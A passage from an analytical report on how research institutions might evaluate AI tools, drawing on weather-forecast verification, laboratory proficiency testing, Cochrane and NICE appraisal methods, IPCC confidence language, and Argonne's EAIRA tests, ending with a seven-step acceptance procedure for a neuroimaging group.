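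Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting sum can influence where such a game ends, and that people who benefited from TREC were more likely to respond. The estimate used 93 US respondents, and the 28 from companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million. They also assumed that nobody else would have created a similar programme, and counted participants' fees and travel as costs but not their working time. All of this makes TREC look better value than it may have been.

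One omission lowers the estimated benefit. Respondents attributed 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC, a share that would have saved US internet users up to 3.15 billion hours, but Rowe and colleagues considered this too uncertain to include. If the costs are right, TREC would have paid for itself even if respondents had overstated its value threefold, so it was probably worth the money. The ratio is too rough to forecast the return on another programme.

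TREC's influence also had a limit that is relevant to AI. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC mattered less to web search from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up in size with those at web search companies.

### How weather services check forecasts

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets a common procedure for checking global forecasts. Forecasting centres calculate the same scores for the same variables and regions, so their results are comparable and it is hard for a centre to avoid admitting where others do better. In its 2025 evaluation, ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, reports that it leads other centres overall in forecasting the upper atmosphere several days ahead, but that some have overtaken it in forecasting conditions near the ground, especially in the short range.

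A widely used score is the *anomaly correlation*. It measures whether a forecast gets the departures from normal weather right. Comparing raw temperatures would be too easy a test, since any forecast that makes the Arctic colder than the tropics would correlate well with reality. The formula is

AC = Σ(f − c)(o − c) / √[Σ(f − c)² × Σ(o − c)²],

where f is the forecast at a location, o is what happened there, c is the normal value for the time of year, and the sums run over all locations. In practice, centres also weight each location by the area it represents. A score of 1 means the pattern of departures is exactly right, and 0 means the forecast pattern has no relation to the real one.

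Suppose normal temperatures in three places are 10, 15 and 20 °C. The forecast is 13, 14 and 21, and the actual temperatures are 12, 15 and 22. The forecast departures from normal are 3, −1 and 1 and the actual ones are 2, 0 and 2, so the score is 8 / √(11 × 8), or 0.85. A forecast of 16, 13 and 22 would get the same score, although its errors are larger overall, because doubling every departure leaves the pattern unchanged. Centres therefore also publish other scores, including the typical size of the error.

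Before a weather service relies on a new model, it runs the model alongside the old one, starting both from the same current weather. Forecasters keep using the old model while the service compares the two and users report problems.

### ECMWF's adoption of a machine-learning model

ECMWF's established model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from equations of physics. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, described in *AIFS* (2024), learns from records of past weather instead. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, reports that ECMWF trained this version on a reconstruction of global weather from 1979 to 2022 and then adjusted it using more recent operational data. The model predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction to make the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

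The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its AI forecasting model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025 and kept its physics-based model, the IFS, running beside it. Its announcement, ECMWF (2025), reports that AIFS beat leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

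Pinnington and colleagues also describe a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast in January 2025, which AIFS forecast accurately four days ahead. Such a storm occurs there about once in a hundred years, and the training data contained few or no examples. The forecast suggests that AIFS can do more than reproduce weather patterns from its training data, but this is a single event that the model's developers selected.

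Comparison with real weather also showed that earlier versions of AIFS produced too much light rain. ECMWF added a final layer to the model that prevents impossible values, such as negative rainfall or more snow than total precipitation. Moldovan and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that these constraints substantially improved rain forecasts.

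AIFS still has trouble with small, extreme events. Part of the reason may be its grid, whose points are about 28 kilometres apart, compared with about 9 for the IFS. Pinnington and colleagues point to how ECMWF trained it, which was to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast of 20 millimetres for both is always wrong, but its squared errors add up to 800. A forecast of 40 millimetres for one town and none for the other is perfect half the time and has a total of 3,200 the other half, an average of 1,600. Training therefore favours the 20-millimetre forecast, which does not show the heavy rain that the towns need to prepare for.

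Blurring also affects probabilities. To estimate them, forecasters run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that differ slightly, and count how many of them predict rain. ECMWF explains that smoothing makes the members of an ensemble too similar, so the stated probabilities may not match how often events occur. One remedy is to train the model with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx,

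where F(x) is the forecast probability of an amount no greater than x, and H(x) is 1 if the actual amount was no greater than x and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, and blurred or overconfident ensembles do worse on it.

Users could examine forecasts from ECMWF's AIFS ensemble before its scheduled release on 1 July 2025, according to a notice quoted in WeatherBELL's *ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More*. ECMWF asked them to read a list of known problems before considering the data for operational use, and to send feedback. ECMWF now publishes scorecards comparing the operational versions of AIFS and the IFS, with a list of known issues for each. Plumridge and Haiden (2025) explained such issues and the verification results to forecasters in *Webinar 2* that November.

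ECMWF builds, tests and uses AIFS, so this evaluation is not strictly independent. That matters less because forecasts can soon be compared with the actual weather, and other centres can check the results. There is also a practical reason to keep both models. AIFS takes its starting conditions from the IFS's estimate of the current atmosphere, so ECMWF could not simply switch off the older system and keep the gains.

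### When laboratories disagree

Proficiency testing helps a laboratory and its customers judge whether its results can be trusted. For example, an organiser sends a chemistry laboratory a water sample with a known lead content and compares the laboratory's result with the known value. National measurement institutes compare their own measurements in a similar way, by passing the same object, such as a metal weight, from one institute to the next.

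The comparison must allow for uncertainty on both sides. A common score is

E_n = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²),

where x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, and each U is an *expanded uncertainty*, usually a margin wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. A result passes if E_n lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the reference value is 10.0 ± 0.2 micrograms per litre and the laboratory reports 10.4 ± 0.3. The difference is 0.4 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.09 + 0.04), or 0.36, so E_n is 1.11. The laboratory fails, even though the two ranges overlap between 10.1 and 10.2. The true value is unlikely to lie in that overlap, because the laboratory's result would have to be too high and the reference value too low, each by close to its stated uncertainty.

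One failure does not prove that a laboratory is incompetent. If both uncertainties are correct and the errors are independent, a competent laboratory will fail about one test in twenty by chance, and has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten tests. It must still find out what happened, because the international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires it to act on a failure so that it doesn't report wrong results to customers. Staff would look for a copying mistake, a badly calibrated instrument or a contaminated sample. If the fault affected earlier work, the laboratory may have to recall reports. A laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose its accreditation for that measurement, which many customers and regulators demand.

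The laboratory may instead conclude that its instrument was sound but its stated uncertainty was too small. With ± 0.35 in place of ± 0.3, the same result would have passed, with an E_n of 0.99. The laboratory would then have to offer customers the wider margin, and might lose some of them to a more precise competitor. That risk discourages laboratories from overstating their uncertainty, but an organiser also needs to set the widest margin that is still useful. Otherwise, a laboratory could pass every test by stating a very large uncertainty.

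### Comparing models before the answer exists

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and share the output in a common format. Researchers cannot wait until 2100 to check a projection, so they compare the models with each other and with past climate.

Agreement between climate models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups that build them share code, data and assumptions, and may all make the same mistake. The spread of their results is not a reliable margin of error either. In CMIP's sixth phase, models estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.8 to 5.6 °C of warming. Instead of adopting that range, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2021 also used evidence from past climates and observed warming, and judged 2.5 to 4 °C likely. Agreement between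 AI analysts is similarly weaker evidence when they have learned from the same papers.

### What AI systems that change every few months would require

Pooling would need a budget for judging new answers whenever important systems appear. The 1999 TREC collection suggests that this can be affordable, since the 3,842 additional judgments were 4% of the original number. The pool should also include work by people and by systems of very different designs, because a pool of similar language models would leave out whatever they all miss. A cycle from February to November is too slow for choosing between current models, so additions would have to continue through the year. Each time new answers are added, assessors could judge some old ones again to show whether their standards had shifted.

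Running two systems side by side requires access to both. ECMWF gives each version of AIFS a number and controls when it changes, and anyone can download AIFS Single 1.0. A research group that uses a company's model over the internet has neither advantage unless the company promises to announce changes and keep the old version available for a fixed period.

The group would also need enough tasks whose correct answers become known quickly. Suppose the old and new systems both attempt 100 tasks. Only the new system is right on 20, only the old one is right on 10, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. The new system's score is ten percentage points higher, but if the systems were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At ten checkable tasks a week, the group would need ten weeks to get this inconclusive result, and the developer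 might have released another model by then. Several laboratories with similar work could reach an answer sooner by sharing their results.

In CMIP's sixth phase, developers had to run a small core set of experiments on each participating model, whatever else they chose to run. Organisers of an equivalent programme for AI scientists could give every new system the same short set of unsolved research problems, under the same conditions, and store the full output. Later researchers could then score that output when the answers became known, even if the system no longer existed. The organisers would still have to replace problems as solutions appeared in training data.

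Proficiency testing is the easiest of these mechanisms to use while AI systems are changing rapidly, because it tests the evaluator. An organiser could ask several laboratories to run one fixed version of an AI system on the same tasks. If the reference score were 60 ± 4 and a laboratory reported 68 ± 3, E_n would be 8 / 5, or 1.6, and the laboratory would have to find out whether its harness, settings or grading had caused the difference. Passing would show that a laboratory could run such a test properly, and much of that evidence would remain useful after the next model appeared.

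For this to work, the company would have to keep the model unchanged for the whole round, just as a chemical sample must stay stable in the post. Each laboratory would have to state an expanded uncertainty, but Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers estimate uncertainty at all. Someone would have to establish the reference score, perhaps by averaging many careful runs at several experienced laboratories. A laboratory that failed would have to face a consequence, such as a funder or journal refusing to rely on its evaluations until it had corrected the fault.

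## What can bodies that appraise evidence, such as Cochrane and NICE, contribute?

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, works mainly with results that others have published, whereas CASP and TREC generate new test results. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also work mainly with published results. These three bodies specialise in deciding what a set of studies shows when the studies vary in quality and disagree.

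Studies of AI tools often disagree for reasons that have little to do with the tools. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) tested how well GPT-4o picked out studies for a review of treatments for anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure. GPT-4o found 100% of the studies that ended up in the review, but between 58% and 100%, depending on the set of records, of the studies that people had kept after reading only titles and abstracts. People keep doubtful studies at that stage and reject many of them after reading the full text. If they keep 50 studies and 10 prove eligible, a model that keeps 29 of the 50, including those 10, finds 58% of the studies people kept and 100% of the eligible ones. Two papers that each reported one of these figures would seem to contradict each other.

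A laboratory choosing a tool rarely has time to find the cause of such a disagreement. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, did this for a class of tools. They searched five databases, narrowed 3,071 records to 19, and checked for bias with a method adapted from one for studies of diagnostic tests.

### How Cochrane judges a body of evidence

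Before a Cochrane team sees any results, it publishes a protocol that fixes the question, the search, the rules for including studies and the planned analysis. Without a protocol, the team could adjust the rules to let in the studies it liked. A protocol for a review of AI systems would also have to specify which versions and harnesses to include, and whether to include developers' own tests.

The team then uses a method called GRADE to rate its certainty in each main finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Findings from randomised trials start at high, and the team can lower the rating for any of five reasons. All five apply readily to a tool that screens studies.

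| Reason to lower certainty | Example for an AI screening tool |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers tuned the instructions on the records they later used for scoring |
| Inconsistency | Recall differs widely between studies and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The study tested a model that the laboratory would no longer use |
| Imprecision | The review contained only 20 eligible studies to find |
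| Publication bias | The developer published only its favourable tests |

Panels would mark down almost every study of AI for indirectness, because models change quickly. Newer models tend to score higher, so an old result might serve as a cautious estimate. But an update can change how a tool treats doubtful cases, so a panel could not assume that every error had become rarer.

Cochrane also doesn't let companies with a financial interest in a review's findings pay for the review. Since 2020 it has required that the first and last authors, and at least two thirds of the team, have no recent financial ties to such companies. Many of the best-known AI test results could not meet that standard, because the developers of the systems produced them.

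### Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis

Cochrane's reviewers have strong reasons to want AI. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that a medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, and that even accelerated reviews early in the Covid-19 pandemic were often out of date on publication. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a survey of 253 reviewers and other evidence specialists, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. Many tools were later abandoned, and the biggest barrier was that reviewers did not know how well a given tool performed.

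Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE) is the field's guidance on this problem. Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that it began with an online survey that drew 164 responses. The first version appeared in September 2024, and by summer 2025 it had become three papers with more than 30 authors. One sets out the duties of reviewers, methodologists, organisations and developers, another explains how to build and evaluate tools, and the third covers how to choose and use them.

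In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which reviews social policy), JBI (which works on health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorsed the aims of RAISE. Their *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) lets authors use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. A person must oversee the tool, and authors remain answerable for the result. They must also report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, giving its version, their evidence that it works and any financial interest they have in it. The organisations ask developers to publish their evaluations and the limits of each tool.

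The third paper turns these principles into five categories of use, which Cochrane has reproduced from the 2026 edition.

| Category | What a review team may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it, usually all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Use the output after measuring the tool's performance on that review |
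| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat the output as a starting point or an addition to the usual method |
| Not acceptable for use | Do not rely on the output |

The category depends on the task as well as the tool. An AI agent may explore the literature at an early stage, but its search cannot replace the formal search. If a language model drafts a protocol, a person must check it. Thomas and Hair put screening, data extraction and quality assessment among the tasks that require validation, because a team cannot check thousands of decisions one by one without losing the time it hoped to save.

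This is a sensible way to divide up permission, and research institutions could copy it for other kinds of work. But each team still has to validate the tool for itself, which Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge takes time, effort and skill, and RAISE sets no minimum level of performance. Cochrane says there is no consensus on how correct even a review done only by people should be, and Tahmasebi and colleagues cite evidence that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, most of them minor.

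The endorsement by four organisations is also less independent than it appears, because nine of the statement's 13 authors had helped to write RAISE. One of them, James Thomas, designed the review software EPPI-Reviewer and works on METIUS, according to the biographies in the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2026). METIUS, a project to build and use AI for evidence synthesis, has £11.5 million in funding over five years, according to UKRI's *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*. In a small field, the people who understand the tools best often build them. Cochrane's two-thirds rule would be a reasonable check on panels that write such guidance.

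### How many studies would a screening tool miss?

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested three language models on five reviews. When the models read titles and abstracts, Llama 3.1 found 90–100% of the eligible studies (its recall, or sensitivity) and reduced the screening workload by 62–97%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well. Qwen 2.5 saved the most work (76–99%) but found only 77–89% of the eligible studies.

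A tool with recall r misses E × (1 − r) of E eligible studies. One of the five reviews had 70 eligible studies, so a tool with 90% recall would miss 7 and a tool with 77% recall would miss 16. A second round of screening, on the full text, can miss more. Llama 3.1's recall in that round was 93–100%. A tool that kept 90% of the eligible studies in the first round and 93% of those in the second would have an overall recall of 0.90 × 0.93, or 84%, and miss 11 of the 70.

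People miss studies too. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone misses 13% of relevant studies, which would be 9 of the 70. Cochrane usually has two people screen independently. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same study only 1.7% of the time (0.13 × 0.13), or about one study in 70. On the same assumption, one person working with a tool that has 90% recall would miss 1.3% (0.13 × 0.10). Both estimates are probably too low, since a vague abstract can mislead both readers. Still, these results support using AI as a second reader much more strongly than using it in place of both people.

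The effect of the missing studies depends on which ones they are. Losing 7 of 70 equally large studies at random would widen the review's margin of error by about 5%. But if the tool tended to miss studies in which the treatment had failed, the review would overstate the benefit, and its margin of error would not reflect that bias.

The amount of work saved also varies for reasons unrelated to the models. The review with 70 eligible studies had only 485 records, so a tool that kept every eligible study could have removed at most 86% of the records. A saving of 97% is possible only when eligible studies are rare, which leaves few from which to estimate recall. A tool that finds 18 of 20 eligible studies has a recall of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. The three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

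### Cochrane starts its own trial

Cochrane could not decide which tools to recommend through appraisal alone, because the evidence on individual tools was scattered across small studies. It therefore set up a trial called CESAR. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues modelled it on the adaptive platform trials that tested Covid-19 treatments (*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, 2026). Such a trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, drops those that do badly and adds new ones without starting again.

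In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR), Gartlehner plans to compare partly and fully automated screening and data extraction with the usual, fully manual method in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The team will record accuracy, time and ease of use, and will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall stays the same.

The researchers will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, one of the limits is a 3% rate of major errors, which are those that could lead to a wrong conclusion. The recall limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI, open to anyone interested in the subject (Flemyng 2025, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*), so they are based on opinion, not on the harm that errors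 do. Gartlehner, in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, says nobody has yet measured that harm and that CESAR will be the first study to try, by tracing how errors affect the conclusions of reviews.

Surviving these rules would be weak evidence that a tool is good enough. A tool that found 180 of 200 eligible studies would have a recall of 90%, with an interval of about 85% to 93%, and would have to leave the trial. A tool that found 18 of 20 would have the same recall, but it would stay because its interval would extend above 95%. With only 10 to 15 reviews, some weak tools could survive because the reviews contained too few eligible studies to rule them out.

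Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane excluded those that were not yet available, had never been evaluated, or would cost too much to use widely. It chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, put five others on a reserve list and stressed that selection was not an endorsement. Gartlehner, who leads the trial, discloses that RTI International, one of his institutions, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He says he has no personal interest in either tool. Because he also co-leads the group that ranked the shortlist, an outside team should be able to reanalyse the data.

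Cochrane aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026. Even if the two tools change soon afterwards, the protocol and trained review teams will still be available for testing their successors.

### NICE's conditional recommendations

NICE often has to decide before the evidence is complete. If a drug is plausibly worth its cost but an important uncertainty remains, such as whether it helps patients live longer, NICE can recommend it with *managed access*. The company agrees a price and a plan for collecting the missing data, usually for no more than five years. NICE then reassesses the drug and either recommends it for routine use or ends the arrangement.

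The data requirement has to be binding. England's original Cancer Drugs Fund, which opened in 2011, paid for drugs without formal agreements to collect data. In 2015 the UK's National Audit Office found that nobody could evaluate the fund's effect on patients, because the data did not exist. NICE took on a central role the following year, and such agreements became part of the scheme.

NICE has a similar procedure for devices and software, called early value assessment. In 2023 NICE let hospitals use nine AI products that outline organs on scans before radiotherapy, provided that a professional reviewed the outlines and the hospitals gathered more evidence. That year it also considered AI software that analyses chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer, and asked for more research before routine use. NICE has also published a statement of what it expects from companies that use AI to produce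 the evidence they submit. According to a library guide from King's College London, one aim of the statement is to help NICE's committees criticise such uses.

Temporary permission with a list of missing evidence would be very useful for AI systems in research, but the five-year limit is far too long. A research institution could let permission expire after a year or when the developer changes the model, whichever comes first. Ending permission would also be easier than in medicine, where patients may depend on the drug.

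The required evidence has to be able to answer the question, and an obvious plan may not produce such evidence. Suppose a screening tool rejects 3,000 records, and the review team finds no eligible studies in a random sample of 300 of them. If the tool had wrongly rejected 28 eligible studies, a sample of this size would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. Most reviews in the screening study had fewer than 50 eligible studies altogether, so 28 would be a large share.

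A better plan would pool complete checks from several teams. With about 240 eligible studies, a test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 95% from one of 90%. The five reviews in the screening study had 192 eligible studies in total, so about six similar reviews would be enough. Several teams using the same version of the tool could collect that evidence within a year, which no single team could do.

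NICE also has authority that a research body would lack. The health service must normally fund the treatments NICE recommends, and patients have difficulty getting the ones it rejects. A researcher whose university withdraws an AI tool, however, can often buy a personal subscription the same day.

### The IPCC's confidence language

The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own, and attaches standard terms to its findings. Each *likelihood* term stands for a range of probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The panel's "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide therefore leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside it.

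The IPCC rates *confidence* separately, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The rating depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Several consistent, independent lines of evidence justify high confidence, while a few conflicting studies justify low confidence at best.

The same scale would suit claims about AI. From the studies above, assessors might conclude with medium confidence that a language model with tuned instructions can find at least 90% of the eligible studies in many medical reviews. They might have only low confidence that a particular new model will do so in a field such as ecology, though a leaderboard would give both cases the same score.

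However, likelihood terms can mislead readers when they appear without numbers. David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words reduced this misreading. Any body that adopted such terms for AI should also print the numbers.

The IPCC's review procedure is much harder to copy. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. Authors must respond to every comment, and review editors check that they do. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 physical science report. The IPCC chose that report's authors in 2018 and stopped accepting new literature six months before publication. On the same schedule, an AI report published at the end of 2026 would have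 authors chosen in the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4 appeared, and would leave out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of that time goes to steps an AI assessment may not need, such as getting nearly 200 governments to agree. The International AI Safety Report, in which an international panel of experts assesses the risks of general-purpose AI, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Two short updates came out in between because a yearly report was too slow. That is a more realistic model for assessing AI in research, though such an assessment would still arrive too late for many purchasing decisions.

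### When an indicator becomes a target

Ratings and thresholds can also do damage, as research metrics have in universities. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the previous two. If two of a journal's 100 articles from those two years received 200 citations each and the other 98 received one each, its impact factor would be about 5, although almost every article was cited only once. Universities still used impact factors to judge individual researchers, and some editors pressed authors to cite their journals to raise the figure.

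The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), published in 2013, recommends that institutions not use journal-based metrics as a substitute for judging the quality of an article or a scientist. The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, sets out ten principles for using metrics. Under these principles, evaluators should use metrics to support expert judgement, not replace it, and let those they evaluate check the data. They should also avoid false precision, review their indicators regularly, and use several indicators, because a single one invites gaming.

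CESAR sets a minimum specificity, the share of ineligible studies a tool correctly rejects, only for full-text screening. At the abstract stage, a tool that kept every record would have perfect recall but save no work. The trial's researchers would notice this because they also measure precision and time. But if Cochrane published only the recall figure and universities bought tools on that basis, developers would have a reason to make their tools keep more doubtful records.

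DORA's history also suggests that principles alone have limited effect. Thousands of institutions have signed DORA, yet many committees still look at where a candidate has published, because reading the papers takes longer. Busy laboratories will be just as tempted to choose an AI system by a single number.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A drug stays chemically the same from trial to pharmacy, unlike the model behind many AI products. Drug companies must also run trials before they can sell a product, and registers list many of those trials in advance, which helps reviewers notice missing results. Sellers of AI research tools have no general duty to run trials before selling them.

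Appraisal also requires enough studies for a useful review. Medical screening has them, but the neuroimaging group has little besides NIBench. A panel could examine how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks and who paid for the work, but it would still have to report low certainty about performance on the group's own data because the necessary tests haven't been done.

Such a panel would be most useful on questions that stay relevant when one model replaces another, such as which errors people miss when they check AI output, or which inexpensive tests best predict performance on real work. It could draw on studies of several generations of models, and a finding that held across them would be a better guide to the next model than any one product's score.

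## How can universities and laboratories test AI systems before and during use?

No outside panel can tell the neuroimaging group how well a system will handle the group's own scans, so the group has to test that itself. Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago, has published one of the fullest accounts of how a research institution can test AI. Its method, EAIRA (Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants), shows how much local experts can learn about a system and how much of their time this takes. EAIRA doesn't specify what score would justify using a system, so an institution also needs a procedure for deciding whether to use it.

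### Argonne's four classes of test

Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, combine quick tests of knowledge with slower observation of scientists at work.

| Class | Who supplies the problems | Who scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Experts, or a language model working from published papers | A program |
| Open-response questions | Experts | Experts, or a program that runs the submitted code |
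| Lab-style experiment | One scientist with a real research problem | The same scientist |
| Field-style experiment | Many scientists, each with a problem from their own work | The scientists, in a survey, and a language model |

For the largest multiple-choice set, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 4,425 questions from 885 review articles in astronomy. For a set covering five sciences, called AI4S, Argonne organised sessions in which 140 experts took part. The experts wrote 720 questions by hand, and language models added 260. By February 2025 reviewers had assessed 317 questions and accepted 254 of them, or 80%. (The paper gives an acceptance rate of 25%, but that is a share of all 980 questions, most of which nobody had assessed.)

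Among the 144 questions with more than one review, reviewers agreed on whether to accept the question only 61% of the time. Cappello and colleagues also had a language model rate the questions, and a classifier that used those ratings predicted the experts' decisions 72% of the time, but a rule that accepted every question would have matched the experts on 80% of the 317 assessed questions.

The AI4S questions appeared very hard. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, answered 26% correctly, when guessing would have given 20%. It scored 49% on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level questions. But the question writers could test their AI4S questions on a smaller Llama 3 model before submitting them, which probably made the set especially hard for Llama models. An institution comparing several systems should not choose tasks based on which ones one of those systems gets wrong.

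The open-response tests examined single fields in more depth. Six specialists wrote questions about atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films, and seven graded GPT-4o's answers. The average quality was 3.7 out of 5, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score, and the graders found at least five fabrications. Answers to harder questions tended to be worse, so a local test of mostly easy questions would overstate the system's performance.

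In a lab-style experiment, a scientist works through a research problem with several models, giving each the same prompts and comparing the responses with what a good human assistant would offer. One such experiment in 2024 concerned air flowing over a wing at close to the speed of sound, and no model proposed the standard numerical technique until the scientist named it. A year later, an expert who assessed newer models on the same problem was impressed by their grasp of the literature but found that their code would still model the shock wave incorrectly.

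In another experiment, GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key idea for saving the state of a long computation without slowing it down, while o1-preview needed one. Cappello and colleagues present this as progress between models, but some of the gain may have come from Argonne's own science-oriented instructions, which o1-preview ran with.

### What Argonne had learned by September 2025

The largest field-style experiment took place on 28 February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories tested AI models on their own problems. *EAIRA* (Cappello, 2025), a later talk on the same method, reports that the scientists worked on more than 2,800 problems and assessed more than 15,000 responses.

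A language model then scored the skills the AI models had shown. The average was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and about 8.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, those scores are about 45 and 79, which would suggest very different decisions about the same conversations. Using another model as the judge barely changed the average on the 5-point scale, so agreement between AI judges did not guarantee a meaningful score. An institution that wants to use an AI judge should first have people grade a sample of the same answers.

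Cappello also reports that checking multiple-choice questions takes more effort than generating them, since a model can write thousands but experts still have to confirm the answers. He considers lab-style experiments the best way to judge a model's actual value to science. They are also the hardest to keep up, because five of them took more than 25 hours and scientists have to repeat them as models improve. Every model in those experiments is now out of date, so the method is more useful to other institutions than the scores.

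Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has wide practical experience that would complement Argonne's. In May 2026 its data scientist Tom Grimes gave a talk on lessons from more than 50 generative AI projects. The laboratory's *PNNL Researchers Showcase AI Leadership at AI+ Expo* (2026) lists the fields the projects covered and describes one successful tool, which sets up ocean models, but does not give the lessons. A published list of what went wrong in those projects would help other institutions decide what to test.

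### Robots and a catalogue of failures

Brookhaven National Laboratory plans to collect such failures for laboratory robots in a project called DART. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (8 October 2026) describes DART and three other projects. Argonne's MAESTRO will study whether robots' skills improve with use and carry over to other instruments. Oak Ridge's TRACE will connect robots, instruments and AI agents through standard interfaces, and develop evaluations that others can rerun. SPIRE, at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, will try out autonomous experiments at large X-ray and electron facilities.

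DART will investigate when a robot's work is reliable and scientifically valid. It will check both whether the robot completed its movements and whether the outcome meets the experiment's requirements. A case from another laboratory shows why checking the movements alone is not enough. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* recounts how the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

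Brookhaven's plan includes simulations of real set-ups, designed to provoke failures, and a "verified failure atlas". The announcement doesn't define "verified". Other laboratories could rely on an entry only if it recorded the task, the exact configuration and what happened, and if someone had confirmed the cause, preferably by reproducing the failure. The atlas should also count successful runs, because twelve spilled samples would be alarming in 100 runs but might be acceptable in 10,000.

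The Department of Energy plans to spend $30 million on the four projects, but only $2 million comes from the 2026 budget and the rest depends on Congress, according to The Vanguard USA. The department also required every testbed to involve industry, as a funded collaborator or an adviser. Robot makers know their machines best, but they should not decide which failures enter the atlas.

### An acceptance test in seven steps

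A university department needs something much smaller than EAIRA or DART. The following procedure would suit the neuroimaging group, and most of it would apply to other kinds of research.

1. Define the use narrowly enough to test. "The system processes scans from our two scanners by following our protocol, and staff draw the conclusions" is specific enough. "The system helps with imaging" is not.
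2. Collect tasks with known answers from the group's own finished work. The answers already exist, which avoids much of the checking that slowed Argonne down. Two people should still review each one. If a fifth of the tasks fail review, as at Argonne, the group needs 75 candidates to end up with 60. The set should include blurred scans and missing files about as often as they occur in practice. The group should store the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and get the developer's written agreement not to train on the tasks.
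3. Fix the pass mark before anyone sees a result. It should reflect how well staff do on the same tasks and how much harm an error would cause. Some errors, such as mixing up two patients, should mean failure whatever the score.
4. Test the complete system that staff will use, with the same model version, harness and instructions. Present some tasks in two equivalent forms. When Cappello and colleagues rewrote chemical formulas in a different but equivalent notation, the models' accuracy fell on most of the datasets.
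5. Permit only the use that the tasks covered. A pass on scans of older adults does not cover scans of children.
6. Log errors during use, along with the total number of tasks, and have staff check a random sample of outputs that nobody has questioned. Otherwise the log will contain only the errors that were easy to notice.
7. Retest when the developer changes the model, or when the group changes its harness, instructions or type of data.

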